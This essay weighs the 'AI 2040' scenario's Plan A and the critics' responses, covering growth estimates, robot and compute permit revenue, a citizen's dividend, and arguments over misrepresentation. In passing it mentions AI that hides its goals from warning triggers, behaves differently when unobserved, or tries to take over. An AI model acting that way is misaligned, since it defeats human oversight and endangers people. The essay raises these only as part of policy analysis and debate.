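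*The industrial explosion* suggests that AI could first direct human workers, until robots are good enough to take over. It guesses that workers would become twice as productive, organisations would be run three times as well, and twice as many people would do manual jobs, which together would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Plan A's permits would let robot numbers double twice in one year, so manufacturers would have to double them 12 times as fast to use every permit. The scenario allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032, while the whole world had fewer than 5 million industrial robots in 2024.

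Growth also depends on demand for the output. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion*, which estimates maximum growth rates, can imagine endless demand from an arms race or a leader who wants to remake the world, but not from ordinary shoppers. The commenter also asks whether consumers could afford the products at all. Plan A's dividend would address this second concern, at least for Americans, by giving them money to spend after their wages stopped.

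Economists' forecasts are far lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists early estimates that AI would add 1.5 or 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. In a RAND model that runs to 2045, economies with AI agents grow 3.8 points a year faster than economies that use AI only as a tool. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers the fastest growth. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, American growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth.

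The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, published that paper, so it can't easily be dismissed as the work of people unaware of AI's progress. But the model covers cognitive work and stops in 2030, before most of the scenario's robots exist. It makes 48% growth in the next three years look unlikely but doesn't test what robots could do by 2035. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review of the arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), reached a conclusion that still seems about right. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strict regulation will be or how much physical bottlenecks will matter.

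### Whether the permits could pay for it

In the scenario, a company that wants another robot has to buy a permit, which costs around $200,000 in 2032, and the government gives most of the fees to American adults. If the number of robots has just quadrupled to 80 million, 60 million of them are new, and one permit for each would raise $12 trillion. A dividend of $45,000 for about 270 million adults also costs about $12 trillion, so the figures are consistent even before counting compute permits. But the total is more than twice what the federal government now collects in a year, and it depends on companies being willing to pay $200,000 per permit.

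The later figures are harder to reconcile. If American output is $34 trillion in 2029 and follows the path above, it will be 19 times as large in 2035, or about $650 trillion. A $1 million dividend would then take 42% of output, and a $1.6 million dividend 66%. The growth example required companies to reinvest half of output. The smaller dividend barely leaves room for that, and the larger one would fit only if people lent much of it back to the companies or the two figures used different price adjustments.

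Krier objects to this step in particular. He doesn't expect 50% growth in 2032, especially if the whole benefit is supposed to come from permit revenue.

### From doing a task to doing the job

His broader complaint is that the model moves far too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to deploy and able to fit into an organisation, and from there to machines that reproduce themselves. A robot that folds laundry in a demonstration still needs insurance, a safety certificate and someone to deal with malfunctions.

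The project replies that it has explained its reasons at length and that Krier doesn't engage with them. One author suspects that Krier either doesn't expect AI ever to automate the whole supply chain for robots and chips, or expects it to happen later. In this author's experience, people who say they disagree about real-world obstacles usually turn out to disagree about how capable AI will be.

The AI deployer who commented on thezvi's post is a counterexample, having mostly deferred to the forecasters on timing. The commenter describes two ways to get past obstacles such as liability and purchasing rules. AI could deal with them itself, which the commenter doubts, or new companies built around AI could drive out the old ones, which has taken decades in the past. The commenter adds that companies have been hiring more people to install AI as the models improve, and that the best score on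 the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, is only 16%.

Both observations describe the AI of 2026, which people still have to manage. They are weaker evidence about the mid-2030s, when the scenario's AI could also handle installation, sales and paperwork. The special economic zones would also speed adoption, since companies could build new factories there without having to change existing ones. Slow adoption would undermine the forecast most in 2030–32, when growth has to jump to about 48% and companies may still be working out how to use the AI they have.

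### Profits and investment

Krier argues that the plan assumes publishing research and taking a share of the profits would hardly affect AI companies' earnings. The authors say they expect the opposite, because the slowdown and total research transparency would cut those earnings dramatically in the short run, compared with a race. In the longer run, they expect higher profits than under a race, because they think a race would probably kill everyone. They still think AI companies would be the biggest winners in the new economy and that Nvidia would keep making large profits.

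Both sides expect disclosure to hurt profits but disagree about whether that is bad. Krier's worry is reasonable because the growth model depends on enormous investment. Suppose a robot does $260,000 of work over its life and costs $50,000 to build and run. Companies could bid $200,000 for the permit and still make $10,000, so the fee alone needn't stop anyone from building robots. But a company that had spent $10 billion developing the robot's AI would make the same $10,000 per robot as a rival that had read the published method, leaving it too little profit to pay for the research.

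The authors want less of that research, at least while the deal lasts. Krier replies that limiting AI in order to spread it is like calling rent control a housing-supply policy. The comparison works well for new algorithms but less well for chips and data centres, which earn money for their owners regardless of who invented the software. Timing is also a problem, because an investor who expects the methods to become public in 2029 has a reason to stop funding research in 2028, whether or not the deal is ever signed.

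### What slower growth would change

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, thinks slower diffusion wouldn't affect the plan's recommendations much. thezvi agrees, though he finds the economic forecasts too optimistic. They are right about the core of the plan, because an AI company could lose control of a system while most hospitals were still choosing a supplier. Other parts depend much more on growth:

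| Part of Plan A | If growth is 10% a year instead of 70% |
|---|---|
| Delaying superintelligence | The case for it hardly changes |
| Tracking chips and publishing research | Still needed to enforce the delay |
| Limits on robots and on growth | Companies would rarely reach them |
| Threat to destroy new compute | Less to destroy, so easier to carry out |
| Citizen's dividend | Far smaller, and perhaps nothing from robots |

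The dividend would shrink faster than the economy. A permit is valuable only if companies want more robots than the limit allows. If they want fewer, its price falls to zero, however rich the country is. The worst case is that AI takes office jobs quickly while robots stay clumsy. Millions of people would then need the dividend, but robot permits would raise nothing. Compute permits might still raise some money, but at 10% annual growth, American output would be about $60 trillion in 2035, and permits that raised 5% of it would pay each adult around $11,000.

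This is a political problem as well as a budget problem. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a commentary on the scenario, argues that the dividend would help the deal survive, since voters would turn against the deal if they bore the disruption while a few companies kept the gains. A president who promised $1 million and delivered $11,000 would also struggle to defend the inspections.

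Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who study AI's possible effects on the federal budget, say that policies that work in several different economic futures would be especially valuable. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, compare eleven policies partly by how well they would hold up across scenarios. Plan A's dividend would do better on that test if ordinary taxes funded a modest guaranteed payment and any revenue from permits were added to it.

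Slower growth affects the economic cost of the slowdown in two opposite ways. If companies take years to absorb new AI, holding back the next model costs them little at first. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's models alone could drive years of growth, given enough data centres. But the loss would be more noticeable. If the ceiling on capability reduced annual growth by one percentage point for ten years, the economy would end up about 10% smaller than it could have been. That would be hard to notice in an economy that had grown 200-fold, but it would equal about three years of growth in one growing at 3%.

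## Checking a document for balance, and checking its critics

A reader who can't test a growth model can still check how a scenario document treats people who disagree with it. Balance doesn't require equal space for every view, since a document that recommends a policy is supposed to take a side. Four questions cover most of it, and a reader can largely answer them from the document and what its authors have published around it:

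- Which views of AI does it represent?
- Do rival plans get the same scrutiny as the one it recommends?
- Who reviewed it?
- Whose interests are missing?

### Which views of AI *AI 2040* represents

Krier thinks *AI 2040* shows that AI safety has a "monoculture problem". In passages quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he says he has been hearing the same kind of plan for nearly a decade. When he worked for the British government in 2018, a prominent safety organisation told him the world should solve alignment and then hand the solution to the United Nations to implement everywhere. He considers Plan A broadly similar, with mechanisms added to fill the gaps.

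The authors reply that in their scenario, private companies work out alignment step by step, while regulators ban only the most obviously dangerous research. They also ask where else anyone has seriously proposed total research transparency. This defends the policy's originality well, but Krier also objects to the premises, which can be familiar even if the policy is original.

Krier calls those premises the "Sand God" view of AI, in which AI has drives of its own, is inherently misaligned and will inevitably try to take over. He prefers the ideas of Eric Drexler, an engineer who describes advanced AI as a collection of services that people direct at particular tasks. The authors answer that their scenario contains many AI systems with many different goals, and that they expect a smooth acceleration over months or years instead of a sudden leap. Krier is therefore wrong if he thinks they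 imagine a single mind. But he also doubts that very capable AI has to have drives at all. The authors reply only that talking about an AI's motivations helps to predict its behaviour, and that engineers at AI companies do it too.

*AI 2040* would be more balanced if one of its paths followed Drexler's view of AI as a set of services. AI in that path would be just as capable as in the others but have no long-term aims. Preventing a few people from controlling all the services would then matter more, while ten years of alignment research would be less useful.

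*AI 2040* also lacks a scenario in which progress stalls. Buterin, quoted by thezvi, points out that every scenario has superintelligence by 2040 unless governments make a herculean effort to stop it. Plans B, C, D and S change what governments do but keep the same technology. *AI 2040* also gives little space to the outlook of *AI as social technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which criticises writers on AGI for their very stylised descriptions of the social institutions it will supposedly transform.

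Plan A assumes that superintelligence is coming, which is acceptable because it states the assumption openly. But an official has to decide before knowing whether the assumption is true, and needs to know what harm the plan would do if it is false. If the United States and China signed the deal in 2029 and AI stopped improving in 2030, the ceiling on capability would restrict nobody, but companies would still have lost their trade secrets and citizens would still be monitored. The deal might also be hard to end, because its supporters could claim that it had caused the slowdown. A few pages on that future would be more useful to a doubtful official than another supplement on the successful one.

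### Whether rival plans get equal scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the Plan A scenario, says that nobody has publicly worked through any rival plan in nearly as much depth. It asks for full scenarios of several rivals, including an indefinite halt, a "CERN for AI" (a single international project with everyone else kept well behind it), and limits on each country's stock of AI chips, similar to the limits arms treaties place on weapons.

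In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, an author says he gave the short stories for the other plans less detail and no definite outcome. He also says that Plan S, the shutdown, "might even be better than Plan A", in which case it deserved a fuller story.

One reader asked why the story for Plan S leaves out technology to enhance human intelligence. The reader argued for a long halt because cleverer people might solve alignment or find a way to delay superintelligence for longer. The author replied that he considers enhancement less important than its supporters do, since cleverer people might simply race faster, and that he was reluctant to dwell on a subject that would anger many people. Both reasons are understandable, but omitting enhancement leaves Plan S without what some of its supporters consider its main benefit, which makes the plan look like waiting for its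 own sake.

Some of the supplements are fairer. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares a shutdown with total research transparency and two milder schemes in a single table of trade-offs. It notes that a shutdown would need no rules on research transparency because there would be no large-scale research to publish.

Unequal detail can also hurt the plan a document favours, because it gives critics more to attack. Plan A specifies data centres in Mongolia and limits on private AI use, and critics have attacked both. A one-page proposal for a "CERN for AI" doesn't say where the buildings would be, so critics can't object to the site. A fair comparison would be between Plan A and a rival plan written at the same length by someone who believes in it.

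### Who reviewed it

Ngo and Masley were useful choices as early reviewers. Ngo disagreed with the framing and published his criticism, and Masley says he has no idea whether the premises are true. Much of the other help came from people closer to the project. An employee of Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum where many of these arguments took place, worked on the project for many months and says that colleagues spent even longer. He thinks it is the best plan that anyone has written up in such detail, but not the best he has seen.

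A reader should also ask whether the reviewers knew the subjects that the authors didn't. The AI Futures Project says that it knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI, that US domestic governance is further outside its expertise, and that its authors aren't economists and had time only for a "relatively scrappy" economic model. It deserves credit for admitting this, but outsiders have criticised these parts of the plan most, so specialists should have been involved before publication.

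### Whose interests are missing

After reviewing the reactions, thezvi wrote that the debate could use more Chinese perspectives. The plan depends on its authors' forecast of China's reaction, yet after publishing it they were still asking for research on how the Chinese Communist Party would see the deal. The obvious remedy is to have Chinese scholars write a scenario covering the same years from Beijing's point of view, and to let them choose an ending in which China refuses the deal.

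AI systems may also have interests. John Wittle, one of the critics thezvi quotes, complains that people in the scenario treat AI as a hostile adversary "all the way up to the very end". He says the plan has a great deal about making AI trustworthy to people but nothing about the reverse. He argues, mostly on practical grounds, that nobody gets real cooperation by forcing it into the other side's mind, because the other side would have every reason to regard that as an attack.

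Wittle understates what the plan offers AI systems. *AI 2040* provides for welfare teams, payment for AI systems' work, a right to refuse tasks they find aversive, and preserving their weights instead of deleting them. But people write all of these rules and could withdraw them. The plan also holds systems as capable as top human experts in place for years, and its main story covers the economic effects of this pause but not what the pause might mean for the systems themselves.

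thezvi partly agrees with Wittle. He says the authors consider how to make deals with misaligned AI but not how to cooperate with AI in order to align it, and that some of the deals seem to reward misaligned systems more than aligned ones. He thinks the authors could fix this without changing the strategy. He doesn't accept Wittle's game theory for 2040 itself, because people would have no leverage left after handing over power, and their cooperation would no longer matter.

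There are practical and ethical reasons to treat AI systems well, and they need different evidence. The practical reason is that a system that expects fair treatment may be more likely to report its faults. Researchers can test this, for example by offering some models a reward for reporting problems and checking whether they report more than models offered nothing. The ethical reason applies only if AI systems can be harmed in a way that matters morally, and there is no agreed test for that. A document could acknowledge this uncertainty and still recommend what to do if they can be harmed in that way.

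Krier thinks the authors are too ready to see AI as a being with its own aims, while Wittle wants them to take those aims more seriously, so no single storyline could satisfy both.

A related gap is in the epilogue, which relies on AI systems being good enough at philosophy to settle most of the remaining questions about the future. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, an author from the AI Futures Project agreed that making AI that competent may be very difficult, and wished they had written and thought about it more carefully.

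### The British and European sets

The British scenarios from the Government Office for Science represent a wider range of views. The question about rival plans barely applies to them, because each department supplies its own policies. A department that tests only its preferred policy will therefore get a one-sided result, even from a fairly balanced set of scenarios. Some interests may also be left out unless someone remembers to ask who loses.

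*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents CFG's set of scenarios, which covers a similarly wide range. Its weak point on review is the overlap with the *AI 2027* team, which probably means some shared assumptions. CFG does worse on rival plans, because its policy document leaves out the options that failed. CFG wrote that document for European governments, so a reader in India or Brazil would have to work out how its twenty policies would affect countries outside Europe.

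### Checking the charge of misrepresentation

Plan A's authors welcomed criticism from Davidson, Ngo and 1a3orn but accused Krier of seriously mischaracterising the plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists six passages under the heading "False Representations". One reader counted 16 quotations under that charge and asked which were false and which were only disagreements. An author replied that all of them were misleading "to varying degrees" but that he probably wouldn't spend more time sorting them. Four of the claims are easy enough to sort into falsehoods and disagreements.

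Krier wrote that the authors see the lack of a "central planner with authority to regulate AI worldwide" as a basic flaw in today's world. The quoted words only state a fact, and Krier added the complaint. The authors say the sentence describes a constraint that the plan has to work within. The summary from 80,000 Hours supports them, since it says the deal would create no single global regulator and each country would regulate its own companies. The authors are right here, and the reader who questioned the list also thought this looked like a real misrepresentation. Krier could have made his point without the quotation, because two governments that ban research methods and cap the number of robots would be doing a lot of planning. One of the authors accepts that, in a sense, any regulation is central planning.

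Krier's claim about the "only three possible outcomes" of AGI also fails. He says the authors expect other countries to join easily because AGI can only take their jobs, cement someone's hegemony forever or get everyone killed. He puts the three outcomes in quotation marks, but not the word "only". The authors say they never claimed the list was complete, and they can't have believed it was, because their plan aims at a fourth outcome in which many countries share the benefits.

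The claim about nationalisation is less clear. Krier said the authors consider "'de facto' nationalisation", with profits redistributed to the public, an optimal response. They answered that they don't propose nationalising AI companies, "as Séb would know if he had read our plan". They are right that companies stay in private hands and compete for profits. But "de facto" means in effect, and Krier was talking about control. Under Plan A, governments would limit how capable a company's models could be, make it publish its methods and charge it for permits to grow. Another reader thought this did sound like de facto nationalisation. The phrase is still an exaggeration, because the owners would keep their profits and choose their own products, much as the owners of a regulated power company do. Krier's description is therefore unfair, but it isn't evidence that he hadn't read the plan.

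The authors are wrong to list Krier's complaint that the plan leaves too little room for trial and error as a misreading. They say "the exact opposite is true" because the delay gives everyone ten more years to experiment. Krier thinks the plan fixes too much before the experiments start, and compulsory publication of all frontier research would be a very big change to make at the outset. Both points can be true, and neither misdescribes the plan.

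The authors then treat Krier similarly. They conclude that "in practice" he is advocating something like Plan D, the unrestrained race. In the passages they quote, he makes an exception for risks such as biosecurity, where he thinks precautions are justified, and says governments could demand a lot more transparency from AI companies. They may predict that his approach would end in a race, but he didn't propose one. One author also told readers that Krier doesn't believe in superintelligence, although Krier had written that this misses the point because his view is about the form AI takes, not how capable it becomes.

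Calling a disagreement a falsehood also makes the real errors harder to see. The reader who asked for the sorting could not tell how accurate the response was. Another reader found the response so angry that they thought better of Krier.

Some critics attack a simplified version of the plan. thezvi quotes the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who described Plan A as "pause and let us figure out what to do" and asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos, Anthropic's 2026 model, safe. Larsen replied that the plan recommends moving quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Tabarrok answered that its first recommendation is still to buy time. That is true, but his 2023 example is an argument against pausing early, which Plan A also opposes, for much the same reason. Krier made the same mistake when he argued that stopping at GPT-2, a model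 from 2019, would have left the world worse off.

Defenders can also simplify their opponents' views. thezvi admits that his list of the top objections isn't written to pass an ideological Turing test, which requires describing a view in a way that the people who hold it would accept. That is a good standard for both sides, and critics need to meet it before they attack the plan.

### Three kinds of objection

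In a review of the AI Futures Project's plan, 1a3orn separates reasons the plan might fail by its authors' own standards from reasons it might destroy things 1a3orn cares about. Most of the objections on thezvi's list fit one of those two groups or a third, for those that reject the premise.

| Objection | Kind | Evidence that could help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence isn't coming soon | Rejects the premise | Dated forecasts of particular abilities, scored later |
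| Markets will make AI safe without help | Rejects the premise | Tests of whether commercial models behave well when they think nobody is watching |
| Washington or Beijing would never sign | Finds a flaw | Officials' reactions to draft terms, and the record of similar agreements |
| Alignment is too hard for the plan to work | Finds a flaw | Trials in which people and AI work together on problems with known answers |
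| The restrictions cost too much freedom | Objects on values | Measures of how much privacy people would lose and how much risk that would remove |

The trials in the fourth row would provide evidence about Soares's fear that people and AI would convince each other of something false. Researchers could plant a persuasive wrong answer and count how often teams accepted it. A good result would be only partly reassuring, because nobody can set a test with known answers for systems much smarter than the people marking it.

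For the first row, one of the plan's authors has published a list of AI milestones and asks sceptics when they expect each one. They may answer "in hundreds of years or never". He asks anyone who rejects the whole list as the wrong way to think about progress to suggest a better one. This is more useful than arguing about whether someone "believes in" superintelligence, because people mean different things by the word.

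Many objections combine different kinds of disagreement. Naam, for example, calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism and also calls the threat made up. We can separate the two by asking whether he would still object if he were convinced that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. If he wouldn't, the argument should be about forecasts, but otherwise better forecasts won't settle it.

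Krier says people's reactions depend mostly on whether they are more afraid of AI, companies or governments taking over. thezvi thinks they should depend mostly on whether someone expects superintelligence. Expecting it should certainly make a person willing to give up more to avoid disaster, but it doesn't determine how much. One reader of the authors' reply to Krier believes in both AGI and superintelligence, and is sceptical of the plan partly for that reason. Someone who expects governments to command very powerful AI may be more afraid of giving them new powers, and it would be a mistake to count that person as an AI doubter.

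Evidence can show that the loss of privacy is larger or smaller than people assume, or that a less intrusive design would work nearly as well. Either finding might change someone's mind without changing their values, though evidence can't settle how much privacy is worth.

A critic can reject the premise and still support parts of the plan. A reader of thezvi's post suggested that a pause could be worthwhile even without superintelligence, for instance to keep companies from releasing models that enable mass cyberattacks until countries have agreed on rules.

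### What to do when the premise is uncertain

Buterin says he is not confident that AI is a normal technology or that superintelligence will arrive in 2030. If he were confident of the first, he would join the detractors. If he were confident of the second, he would be closer to the authors, whose plan he calls naive in a world where every other option is "naive squared". He thinks the detractors see naivety more readily in international cooperation than in the assumption that the arrival of superintelligence will go well by itself.

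His first answer is to do things that are worth doing in both worlds, a programme he calls d/acc, for defensive acceleration. It includes secure hardware, mathematical proofs that software does what it should, protection against pandemics, reliable food supplies and better ways for the public to work out what is true. Preparations for an engineered pandemic, for example, would also help in a natural one. thezvi agrees that these things are worth doing but says they won't be enough if superintelligence arrives.

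Buterin's second answer is for sceptics of AI risk and people worried about it to agree now on which events would count as proof of serious trouble. His examples are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25% and something involving "slaughterbots", small drones that kill without a human operator. If enough of these happened within a set period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Both sides could accept this because each expects its own prediction to come true.

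Both sides might sign because each thinks it is getting the better deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the sceptics would lose 100 points from a slowdown and see a 5% chance that the triggers will be met. Their expected loss from signing is 5 points. The worried side sees a 10% chance of winning a slowdown through ordinary politics and a 60% chance that the triggers will be met. By its own estimate, signing raises the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 60%, and the slowdown would have its former opponents' consent.

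The difficulty is choosing events that come early enough. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 without AI, so the agreement would have to address causes. More seriously, AI companies may automate their own research before they automate most other jobs. Unemployment could still be low when an intelligence explosion began, and a system that was hiding its goals might not set off any trigger. Measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research would give more warning, but sceptics would be less willing to accept a trigger that might be reached without visible harm.

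thezvi would love such a deal if it were credible, but he asks who would make it and why anyone should expect the parties to honour it. He says people have rushed past a long series of events that they used to consider obvious red lines, almost without a second thought. Buterin's version is also easy to honour in name only, since a government could declare itself more open to a slowdown and then decide against one. He suggests that Elon Musk could rebuild his social network to help the public find and make bargains of this kind, and admits that this is probably naive too.

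Congress could make the promise harder to ignore by passing a law that imposed specific limits once an independent body certified that the events had happened. The slowdown would then start without another vote, and politicians would have to vote publicly to stop it. They might well do so, particularly if the affected companies had become much richer by then.
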